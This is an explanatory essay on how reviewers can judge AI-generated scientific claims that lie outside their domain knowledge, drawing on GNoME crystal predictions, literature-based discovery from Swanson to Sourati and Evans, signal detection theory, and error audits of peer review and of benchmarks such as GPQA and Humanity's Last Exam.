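# Machine scientific outputs that fall outside any reviewer's domain knowledge

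## How could chemists judge the crystals that an AI predicted?

AI systems now make scientific claims in large numbers, including predicted crystals, protein structures and mathematical proofs. Anyone who judges which of these claims are true and which are new is a reviewer, whether a journal referee, a critic who writes after publication or an evaluator employed by a company. Reviewers rely on domain knowledge, meaning the reference cases, rules and methods used to judge claims in a field. Some claims fall outside it, such as those that involve chemistry nobody has worked on, an effect nobody has seen, or a combination of fields that no single expert covers.

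A reviewer can accept a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Stricter reviewing reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, and laxer reviewing does the reverse. To reduce both, a reviewer needs better knowledge of the subject or a better test. Inorganic crystals are a useful starting point because reviewers knew a great deal about them.

### What GNoME predicted

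In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a set of neural networks that estimate the energy of a crystal. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 were still stable when the new structures were also compared with one another.

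In this work, a compound is "stable" if no other compound or mixture of compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it. A crystal above the hull can decompose, which is why Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, presented stability to a general audience as a requirement for any use in technology.

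The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation. A chemist supplies the elements and the positions of the atoms in the unit cell, the small block that repeats to fill the crystal, and the calculation estimates the crystal's energy with its atoms at rest, in effect at absolute zero. DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so GNoME's networks screened the candidates first. One procedure swapped some of the elements in known crystals for others, which gave more than a billion candidates. Another started from only a chemical formula and tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms. DFT then checked the candidates the networks rated as promising, and the DeepMind team added the results to the training data for the next round. For the element-swapping procedure, the share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80%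 over six rounds.

The result is a list of calculated structures. Experimentalists had independently made 736 of them, which is evidence for the method, but nobody had samples of the great majority to examine.

### Structure types, space groups and the ICSD

Table salt and magnesium oxide contain different elements, but their atoms are arranged in the same pattern, a structure type that chemists call rock salt. A space group is the full set of symmetry operations (rotations, reflections, shifts and their combinations) that leave a crystal's pattern unchanged. The least symmetrical of the 230 space groups is P1, whose only symmetry is the repetition of the unit cell. Crystals of quite different structure types can have the same space group.

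The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the world's largest collection of fully determined inorganic crystal structures. It held 299,045 entries in April 2024, according to the technology site The Stack.

*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a predicted crystal can be new. A compound is compositionally new if nobody has reported its formula, even if its structure type is already known. It is structurally novel if no known structure type is an adequate precedent for it. Structural novelty is much rarer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that AI models have so far produced only compositional novelty. But Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind report 45,500 new prototypes, a term close to structure type, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, a public database of computed compounds.

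### Matching a prediction to a known compound

A few months after the GNoME paper, Cheetham and Seshadri, two solid-state chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through part of its list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they asked whether a laboratory could make the predicted compounds, whether the compounds were more than trivial extensions of known ones, and whether they showed any sign of being useful. They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in the public GNoME Explorer showcase. Because they had deliberately picked out problems in those entries, they also drew ten compounds at random from the full database of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

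Much of that verdict rests on the ten random draws. Cheetham and Seshadri found a counterpart in the ICSD for each one, usually with a more symmetrical space group. They analyzed one entry, Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11, as follows.

Five elements in the proportions 4:8:4:1:11 don't resemble a familiar compound. But hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table, and Cheetham and Seshadri thought their atoms would almost certainly share the same sites at random. Niobium (Nb) would probably join them in a compound so rich in metal. If all three count as a single metal M, the formula is M16Ir8N4, which simplifies to M4Ir2N. They then searched the ICSD for compounds of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen and found Zr4Ir2N, which chemists had described in 1967.

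The one remaining discrepancy was that the cubic cell of Zr4Ir2N has four times the volume of the predicted cell. The predicted cell is very nearly a rhombohedron, a cube stretched or squashed along its diagonal, with angles of 59.7°. A face-centred cubic crystal can also be divided into rhombohedra with angles of exactly 60°, each with a quarter of the cubic cell's volume. The prediction would therefore be new only if zirconium, hafnium and niobium each occupied their own sites, which Cheetham and Seshadri thought unlikely.

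Other matches required less geometry. Ac4P8S28Tl8 matched a known thiophosphate once they replaced actinium with lanthanum and thallium with rubidium, since the elements in each pair have the same charge and similar chemistry. Each identification required an entry in the ICSD and knowledge of which elements can substitute for each other.

But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, all ten compounds in a random sample would still have one about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri claimed only that "a large fraction" of the compositions adopt known structures, and they expected the list to include some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one.

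A later measurement supports that caution. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, sorted 167,500 ICSD entries into clusters of similar structures and kept the clusters as they stood in 2010. Of the real crystals reported after 2010, 60.6% fell within an existing cluster, compared with 36.4% of 5,000 GNoME structures. Yet 76.8% of the GNoME structures had proportions of elements that also occur among known compounds. For computed compounds from the Materials Project, which are independent of GNoME, the share within an existing cluster was 35.8%.

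These figures come from a subset that DeepMind released, which it selected by a rule it has not fully described, and a crystal outside a cluster may still have a counterpart that a chemist would recognise. Even so, the figures make it doubtful that every GNoME entry would match as easily as the ten did.

DeepMind told the technology news outlet 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper and had deliberately included known structures with different elements. This reply is partly convincing, since a new composition in a known structure can be useful. Aykol (2024), one of the GNoME researchers, pointed in a slide presentation to new four-element chlorides that chemists had made with the help of GNoME's stability predictions.

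### A match that the software missed

Cheetham and Seshadri noted that nobody could check almost 400,000 compositions by hand. Automatic checking also has problems, as in the case of MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers checked its predictions for novelty against a reference set that included the ICSD. They presented the oxide TaCr2O6 as a new prediction, made it in the laboratory, and found that tantalum and chromium shared the same sites.

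In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), the chemist Juelsholt showed that the product has the same structure as an oxide with equal parts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported that oxide in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. It was in both the ICSD and MatterGen's reference data. The records weren't matched because tantalum and chromium share sites in the 1972 structure but occupy separate sites in the prediction, and because the 1972 coordinates are rotated by 90°. Once this rotation is corrected, the oxygen positions agree within measurement error.

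The predicted crystal does differ from the known oxide in its proportions, with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms instead of one for one. Juelsholt places both in a continuous series of compositions, and acknowledges that chemists dispute whether a new point in such a series counts as a discovery. His reanalysis of the developers' data put the actual sample at 0.43 tantalum to 0.57 chromium, closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. Apart from some iron-based oxides, he found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions.

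Better software can help chemists check whether a predicted crystal is already known. Zhang and colleagues searched the ICSD and the Materials Project on an ordinary desktop computer, using a measure that compares the positions of atoms regardless of the space group or cell listed in the record. Anosova (2026) reports that a geometric search of this kind found near-duplicates in the ICSD for all the crystals that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had claimed as new, and that a manual search had missed these near-duplicates. The search is faster than a chemist's, but it can only find compounds that someone has already recorded.

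### Rules about which atoms share a site

Matching a predicted crystal to a known one depends on judging which atoms mix. The rule is that rare earths close together in the periodic table, such as terbium and samarium, do not separate onto different sites at the temperatures used to make most inorganic compounds. Many entries in GNoME's database break this rule. In TbSmSeO2, for example, the two metals occupy distinct positions, even though both carry a 3+ charge and have similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms).

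DFT calculations can wrongly predict an ordered crystal because they leave out entropy. At a temperature T, the most stable arrangement of a crystal is the one with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy and S the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are available. When equal numbers of two ions mix at random, the entropy is k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin this lowers the free energy by about 60 thousandths of an electronvolt per site. An ordered arrangement is more stable only if it saves more energy than that, and there is little reason to expect such a saving when the two ions are so alike. A calculation at absolute zero drops the TS term, so it predicts the ordered crystal even if its energy is only slightly lower.

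The same omission makes known compounds look new. Ordered TbSmSeO2 has lower symmetry than the known La2SeO2, and so a different space group. If the two metals are mixed, it has the same structure as La2SeO2. Some of DeepMind's 45,500 new prototypes may be ordered variants like this, since a program that classifies structures by their listed sites would put each variant in a separate class.

Cheetham and Seshadri describe their field as working from "experience and empirical knowledge", and the rule about rare earths is a good example. Thermodynamics explains why similar ions should mix, but chemists learned which ions are similar enough from the compounds they had made. The rule is reliable for a new compound only to the extent that it resembles those compounds.

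### Comparing the whole list with known crystals

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted the space groups of all 384,870 entries in GNoME's database. The two most common groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P21/c, each account for about 8% of its structures, but only 1.56% and 0.7% of GNoME's. The four most common groups in GNoME's database all lack a centre of symmetry and together make up about a third of the entries. Only one group without a centre of symmetry is among the ICSD's top 24, with about 1% of structures. P1, the space group with the least symmetry, accounts for 10.2% of the predictions. Over 98% of known crystals have more symmetry than P1, according to Hippalgaonkar (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*.

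The predicted crystals also differ from known ones in their ingredients. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) finds three or more metals in 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made and in 81% of the four-element GNoME structures that it rates as possible to make. That is roughly what one would expect if many predictions split a single metal site among several similar metals.

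Counts like these can expose a fault in a whole list with little work, but they cannot show that any particular entry is wrong. An unusual distribution is not necessarily an error, because a truly new region of chemistry might also have unusual symmetries. Cheetham and Seshadri could treat the surplus of low-symmetry crystals as a fault because the rule about similar atoms explained where it came from.

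### Where the known cases run out

Matching, rules and statistics all rely on the same records of known crystals, so errors in those records affect all three. Zhang and colleagues regrew LuNiSn4, a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin, and found that the structure on record since 2000 was wrong. The error had already spread to several related compounds in the Materials Project. A reviewer who checked a correct prediction for this family against the record would have had reason to reject the prediction.

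The same work shows that reviewers can sometimes judge a new structure type. The complete structure of the related compound GdNiSn4 has no precedent in either database, but it consists of two alternating kinds of slab that chemists already knew from other compounds. Zhang and colleagues explained why the slabs fit together and supported the explanation with calculations.

Cheetham and Seshadri could name no known counterpart for TbSmF30, an entry in the GNoME Explorer. Terbium and samarium ions with a charge of 3+ would together balance six fluoride ions, but the formula has thirty. In the predicted crystal, much of the surplus fluorine forms F2 molecules, some of them isolated and others forming links between the metal atoms and their surrounding fluorines. Cheetham and Seshadri knew of no fluoride with either feature.

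The two chemists had good objections to TbSmF30. Its formula breaks the usual rules of valence, and it puts terbium and samarium on separate sites. They also suspected an error in the calculation, because DFT has known difficulty with the energy of gaseous components, here fluorine. Such an error would explain why the database contains other compounds with far too many negative ions, but they reported no corrected calculation to confirm it. The valence rules summarise compounds that chemists already know, and true predictions have broken such rules before. The chemists are very probably right about TbSmF30, but their conclusion was only that its existence at ordinary pressure "seems highly improbable", whereas for Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 they could give the catalogue number of the compound it resembled.

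## When does a claim fall outside every reviewer's knowledge?

TbSmF30, the fluoride that Cheetham and Seshadri could not match to any known compound, is an example of unfamiliar chemistry. Solid-state chemists can understand the prediction, but they know of nothing similar enough to compare it with. A claim can also fall outside reviewers' knowledge because it reports a new phenomenon that scientists have no agreed test for, or because it joins two fields whose members know little about each other's work.

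Reviewers of unfamiliar chemistry lack comparable examples but may still have a good test. If an AI system predicted that a compound unlike any known one was a superconductor, a laboratory that managed to make it could run the standard tests, checking whether its electrical resistance falls to zero and whether it expels a magnetic field. With a new phenomenon, the test itself is in doubt. A chemist can check a thermometer in ice water before using it on an unknown compound, but there is no known source for checking a detector of radiation that nobody has observed. If the detector records nothing, reviewers cannot tell whether it has failed or the radiation does not exist.

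A claim that spans two fields can fall outside every reviewer's knowledge even when both fields have good examples and good tests. A pharmacologist may know what a drug does to the blood, and a rheumatologist may know what goes wrong with the blood in a disease. Each can judge half of the claim that the drug treats the disease, but neither knows enough about the other half to judge whether the halves fit together. A claim can present several of these difficulties at once, for example if it reports a new effect in a new class of compound.

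### When reviewers only lack time

The length of GNoME's list was mostly a problem of time, since ten times as many chemists could have checked about ten times as many entries. More chemists with the same training would not have helped much with TbSmF30, because they would have searched the same records and also found no precedent.

A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether more work by people with the reviewers' present knowledge would settle the claim. The distinction is blurred for claims between fields, since a reviewer with a free year could learn the other field. Reading cannot help in the same way with a new phenomenon, because scientists have not yet agreed on how to test for it.

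The distinction matters because the usual response to a backlog is to recruit more reviewers, which produces more verdicts but doesn't improve them if the reviewers lack the relevant knowledge.

### Swanson's fish oil hypothesis

The founding example of a claim between fields dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. In this condition, the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Papers on Raynaud's linked it to thick, slow-flowing blood, and papers on fish oil reported that the oil made blood less viscous, but nobody had put the two findings together.

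Swanson reached the hypothesis by reading, without running any experiments himself. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his work, describes the procedure. The researcher starts with a medical problem C and a possible remedy A, searches the titles of papers on each, and lists the terms B that appear in both sets. If some papers connect A to B and others connect B to C, then A may affect C. Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that were "complementary but disjoint", meaning that they have no articles in common but together imply something new. He called these implications "undiscovered public knowledge". He also used this approach to link magnesium with migraine. The review describes this as remarkable for someone who was not a physician.

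*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) soon reported a clinical test. A team at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. Some had primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes over six weeks (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect).

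The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's. Among patients with this form who reacted to cold at the start, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. They reported p = 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives about 0.16. The comparison is therefore weak evidence by itself. Finger blood pressure at 10 °C also favoured fish oil (p = 0.02).

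Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited the Albany trial as support for his general argument that separate literatures can hold new knowledge. The trial supports the medical hypothesis, at least for primary Raynaud's. But someone might have tried fish oil without him, since the Albany team justified its trial by the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels, which a circulation specialist could have known about. The evidence also grew slowly, and *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids for the condition.

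*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* later used a computer search to rank everything that the literature linked only indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their strength. By the same measures, magnesium came 166th and 458th for migraine. The comparison is not entirely fair to Swanson, who did not start from a disease and rank every possible remedy. But it shows that a chain from A to B to C is easy to produce, and that most of the work lies in judging which of the thousands of chains is worth a trial.

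### How Sourati and Evans measure the gap

Swanson asked whether two literatures had any articles in common. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, instead measured how far apart the researchers are. They studied claims that a known material has a certain property, counting drugs as materials and the ability to treat a disease as a property.

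They began with a hypergraph, a graph in which a single edge can join any number of points rather than just two. Each paper is an edge that joins its authors to the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. They built the hypergraph from about 1.5 million papers on inorganic materials and, for drugs, from the MEDLINE database of biomedical research.

A program then takes random walks through the hypergraph. Each walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse). The program picks a random paper that mentions the property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper that includes that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. Each step imitates something a scientist might do, such as talking with a co-author (a move from one author to another) or drawing on past work (a move from an author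 to a material). If two literatures have no researchers in common, walks rarely cross from one to the other.

The walks can connect topics that few papers link directly. Before 2020, hardly any papers mentioned both coronaviruses and the hormone progesterone. Many walks still linked them through papers on virology, immunology, sex differences in disease, and female reproduction. Researchers later started two trials of progesterone for COVID-19, partly because women were dying of it at a lower rate than men.

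Sourati and Evans used a program to list the 50 most accessible materials for each property, based only on papers published before a chosen year, and then compared the lists with what scientists later reported. For three energy-related properties, the predictions were about twice as precise as those of a model trained on the papers' text but not their authorship. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the predicted drugs entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those predicted by the text-based model.

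These results show that the program can predict what scientists will study, but not that the claims are true. A COVID-19 drug counted as a discovery once it was in a registered trial, whatever the trial found. An inorganic material counted once a paper mentioned it together with the property, which would include a paper reporting that it lacked the property.

To explain why some connections appear sooner than others, Sourati and Evans defined expert density. Let A_P be the set of researchers who have recently published on the property and A_M the set who have recently published on the material. Then

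expert density = |A_P ∩ A_M| / |A_P ∪ A_M|,

which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number of people in either. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index. Suppose 200 people have worked on a disease, 150 have worked on a drug, and 5 have worked on both. The two groups together contain 200 + 150 − 5 = 345 people, so the expert density is 5/345, or about 1.4%. It would be 0 if the groups had nobody in common and 100% if they had exactly the same members.

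Scientists usually made the connection sooner where expert density was higher. The relationship was strong for the energy-related properties and for COVID-19, but weak for other diseases. The correlation between density and date of discovery was statistically significant for 67 of 100 diseases. All but one of these correlations were negative, as expected, but they averaged only −0.18.

### Predictions that scientists are unlikely to make

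A program that can find the connections within scientists' reach can also avoid them. Sourati and Evans scored each candidate material on its distance from the property, measured as the shortest path between them in the hypergraph, and on its plausibility, measured by how closely a language model trained on earlier papers associates the two. A mixing coefficient β, from −1 to 1, sets the balance between the scores. Positive values favour materials far from the property's researchers, and negative values favour materials close to them. Only plausibility counts at β = 0, and only distance counts at −1 or 1.

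One rule that behaves this way multiplies plausibility by 1 − |β| and distance by β, then adds the results. Suppose both scores are in standard deviations above average. Drug X has a plausibility of 2.0 and a distance of −1.0, since many researchers know both it and the disease. Drug Y has a plausibility of 1.6 and a distance of 1.0. At β = 0, X scores 2.0 and Y scores 1.6, so the program chooses X. At β = 0.25, X scores 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and Y scores 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.45, so the program chooses Y, which is slightly less plausible but which researchers are less likely to consider.

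As β rose, fewer predictions matched later discoveries, and scientists usually took longer to reach the ones that did. For 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19, the average wait increased with β. By the end of the study period, scientists had studied none of the predictions about preventing COVID-19 made at β above 0.4.

A prediction that nobody has studied might be bad. To find out, Sourati and Evans scored the predictions with models based on existing theory. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, they calculated the power factor, one component of efficiency, using density functional theory, the method behind GNoME's energies. For ferroelectrics, they estimated polarization strength. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's protein targets are to the proteins involved in the disease, in a network of known protein interactions. Such scores were available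 for 178 of the 404 properties.

As β increased, the theoretical scores stayed high for much longer than the matches with later discoveries. The scores did not collapse until β was near 0.4, and before that the predictions' average score rose above the average for materials that scientists later discovered. The best range for most properties was β between 0.2 and 0.3, where predictions were unlikely to come from scientists but still scored well on theory.

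This is good evidence that researchers overlook plausible combinations, but weaker evidence that the combinations work, because the theoretical scores are themselves predictions. Sourati and Evans call the scores conservative because they rest on widely accepted models that scientists in the field could consult. For the same reason, the scores can help identify a promising drug known to researchers in the wrong field, but not a material whose behaviour existing theory does not cover. The study therefore concerns claims that fall between fields and provides little evidence about new phenomena.

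### Who has published and who could judge

Sourati and Evans built their measure to predict discoveries, but it also gives a first estimate of how hard it would be to find a reviewer. The people in the overlap, five in the example above, have worked on both halves of the claim.

But the density can mislead, because it depends on the size of the groups as well as on the overlap. If 2,000 people had worked on the disease, 1,500 on the drug and 50 on both, the density would still be about 1.4%, but an editor would have 50 people to ask instead of 5. If the groups had only 20 members each and shared 5, the density would be about 14%, but the editor would still have only 5 people to ask. An editor should therefore count the people in the overlap as well as calculate the density.

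The measure also counts publications, which are an imperfect sign of competence. Sourati and Evans counted only papers from the five years before each prediction, so the overlap would miss a retired chemist who once worked on both subjects. It would also include a co-author who ran the statistics for one drug trial, even if she could not judge the pharmacology.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried another way to measure which ideas are within a community's reach. They broke 16,068 papers on large language models into 273 recurring ideas and trained a model to estimate which combinations a researcher might produce, given the ideas that researcher has already used. They could not rely on graph distances because machine learning researchers publish so widely that two steps connect nearly every pair of ideas. A gap that is easy to measure in materials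 science can therefore seem to disappear in a field whose researchers work on a wider range of topics.

Artiles and colleagues call their score a lower bound, since researchers can conceive of more than they publish. Researchers can also judge more than they publish, probably by a wider margin, because checking a finished argument is usually easier than thinking of it. Artiles and colleagues chose to score an idea by its median match among the closest researchers, so that one person with unusually broad interests cannot make the idea count as available. This makes sense for predicting what a community will do, but an editor looking for a reviewer may need exactly that person.

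A high density of experts does not always make reviewing better. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) points out that scientists can trust a result directly, by understanding how a colleague got it, or indirectly, by knowing the colleague's reputation. Both are easier for people who work closely together. But close colleagues also share methods, data and assumptions, so their judgments are less independent and they may all make the same mistake. An editor can find many qualified reviewers for a claim in a crowded area, but they are likely to make the same errors. Reviewers of a claim that spans distant fields will be more independent of one another, but they may have no good reason to trust the half they don't understand.

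### Claims that nobody could understand

Swanson's hypothesis was unfamiliar, but any physician could understand it on first reading. Duede and Evans separate claims like this from a more difficult kind. They call an AI a "cultural alien" if it proposes combinations that no current scientist would think of, and that seem strange to scientists but still make sense to them. A "cognitive" alien would make predictions that no human scientist could understand or represent. Their example is a pattern of scientific associations in a thousand dimensions that cannot be reduced to anything simpler.

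The predictions made at β between 0.2 and 0.3 are culturally alien. Each one states that a named material has a named property, so people can understand and evaluate it once it is written down. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point about the alien hypotheses in the work of Artiles and colleagues. The predictions lack a reviewer who already knows both the material and the property, but training or collaboration can in principle supply one.

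It is less clear whether cognitively alien claims exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the concepts a machine can use from those a person can use. Some concepts that only the machine can use may become understandable to people with effort or a good explanation. The rest are "alien concepts", which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The paper conjectures that few alien concepts matter to how neural networks behave, an assumption researchers have to make when they try to explain the networks from the inside.

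Some claims that seem beyond human understanding are only too hard for people to find. Sourati and Evans suggested in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) that an AI could compensate for limits that all people share, such as the difficulty of searching through mixtures of many drugs. With 4,000 approved drugs, there are about 8 million possible pairs and about 8.5 quadrillion possible mixtures of five. No person could consider them all, but a reviewer could read the recipe for any one mixture, and a clinic could test it. The reviewer might still not understand why it works if the effect depends on interactions among all five drugs.

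The philosopher Paul Humphreys stated the general problem in 2009, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He asked how people can understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed their own abilities, and called this the "anthropocentric predicament". A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. For example, a computation with more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime is essentially opaque to people.

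Humphreys was writing about methods, and an opaque method can still produce a claim that people understand. GNoME's networks do more arithmetic than any chemist could follow, but a chemist can still check the crystals they propose. Conversely, a program that tests every mixture of five drugs in a dish follows a procedure anyone could describe but may find a mixture whose effect nobody can explain.

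## How well do reviewers judge claims outside their own field?

A claim that joins two fields usually goes to a reviewer who knows only one of them. *GPQA* (2023) provides the clearest measurement of how well such a reviewer does. Rein, Hou and colleagues collected 546 difficult four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had PhDs in these subjects or were studying for them. Other experts in the same field answered 65% of the questions correctly. People with equally advanced training in a different field answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These outsiders could search the web but not use AI chatbots, and they spent more than half an hour on the average question. The gap was widest in chemistry, where experts scored 72% and outsiders 31%.

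Some of the experts' errors were slips that they recognised on seeing the answer, and leaving these out raises their score to 74%. The gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller on everyday claims, since Rein and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that outsiders got wrong. In another respect, GPQA is easier than real reviewing, because one of the four answers is always meant to be right and rests on knowledge that specialists already have. A reviewer judging a claim that is new to every field has no list of answers to choose from and often nothing to look up.

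### What a reviewer's approval is worth

A reviewer can accept few false claims just by being strict, so a low rate of false acceptances is weak evidence of skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates a reviewer's strictness from the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is called discriminability and written d′.

The theory assumes that each claim strikes the reviewer as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The reviewer accepts every claim above some level of plausibility, and a stricter reviewer sets that level higher. In practice,

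d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A second reviewer, working outside his field, accepts 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones, so his d′ is about 0.25. Both receive the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true.

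| Reviewer | d′ | True claims accepted (of 100) | False claims accepted (of 900) | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.12 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Weak | 0.25 | 55 | 405 | 12% |
| Weak but strict | 0.25 | 15 | 90 | 14% |

Before review, a claim has a 10% chance of being true. The strong reviewer's approval raises the chance to 47%, while the weak reviewer's raises it only to 12%. In the last row, the weak reviewer is strict enough to pass as few false claims as the strong one, but he rejects 85 of the 100 true claims, and his approval is still weak evidence that a claim is true.

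The result also depends on how many claims are true to begin with. If half were, a claim approved by the strong reviewer would have an 89% chance of being true, and one approved by the weak reviewer would have a 55% chance. For most kinds of AI-generated claim, nobody knows what proportion are true.

GPQA scores can be converted to the same scale if we assume that people choose the answer that seems most plausible to them. The experts' 65% correct then corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, and the outsiders' 34% to about 0.3. Even with web access and half an hour per question, the outsiders were only slightly better than the weak reviewer in the example.

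### Errors that reviewers in the right field miss

Experts also miss many errors in their own subjects. Medical journals have measured this by sending reviewers papers with deliberate mistakes. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors. Among them, 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions, and 15 reviewers recommended publication.

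Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and reported it in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* The researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

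The errors in these tests were mostly mistakes of method, such as biased assignment of patients to treatments, which a reviewer of clinical trials should recognise whatever the disease. A reviewer who didn't know the subject either would presumably find fewer. But every paper in the tests was flawed, so they could not show how often the same reviewers would object to a sound one. A reviewer who objected to everything would have scored well, and d′ cannot be calculated from the results.

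Benchmarks for AI models give a different kind of evidence, because other people later check the answers that reviewers approved. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, to test leading AI models. They sent a question to reviewers only if such models had failed it. Under the rules in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes, and they could pass an answer that they lacked the knowledge to check.

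FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific papers, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent, Crow, compared each official answer with the literature, and independent experts reviewed the findings. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how the question was interpreted.

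One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule can be used after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, citing the US standard for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as applying that limit only to vials, and concluded that an ampoule must be used immediately. A biologist who had never worked in a pharmacy would have had no reason to doubt the official answer. A quick web search might not have helped, because slides from a Californian pharmacy meeting can easily give the same wrong impression.

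Running the AI filter before the review made matters worse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 submitted questions had a wrong official answer, and that AI models could correctly answer 70% of the other 950. The filter would remove 665 sound questions and leave 285. It would remove almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answered one correctly would be marked wrong. Reviewers would then receive a set in which about 15% of the official answers were wrong, instead of 5%. The same can happen with scientific claims if reviewers see only those that contradict what most experts would have predicted.

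Phan and colleagues later had experts recheck samples of the exam and reported lower figures, with disagreement on 15.4% of the questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Counting choices like this may explain much of the difference from FutureHouse's result. An expert who disagrees with an answer can also be wrong, so these disagreement rates are not exactly error rates.

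Reviewers can miss errors even in mathematics, which should be easier to check because a proof does not depend on disputed data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissioned mathematicians to write and review the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Epoch AI had added harder problems and may have counted smaller errors in 2026. Still, only a handful of specialists can check a problem that only a handful can solve, and the first estimate seems to have been much too low.

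### Scoring proposals near and far from one's own work

Unlike these studies, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) varied how far the reviewers were from the subject. The researchers recruited 142 experts and randomly assigned each of them 15 of 150 research proposals submitted to a medical school, without revealing who had written the proposals. They measured distance by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those on the expert's own publications.

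Experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work and to highly novel proposals, which combined subjects that earlier papers had rarely or never combined. A specialist might mark down a nearby proposal because she sees weaknesses that others miss, or because she applies a stricter standard to her own area. In signal detection terms, the first explanation implies greater sensitivity (a higher d′), and the second implies only a stricter threshold. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, because there is no record of how well each proposal would have worked out.

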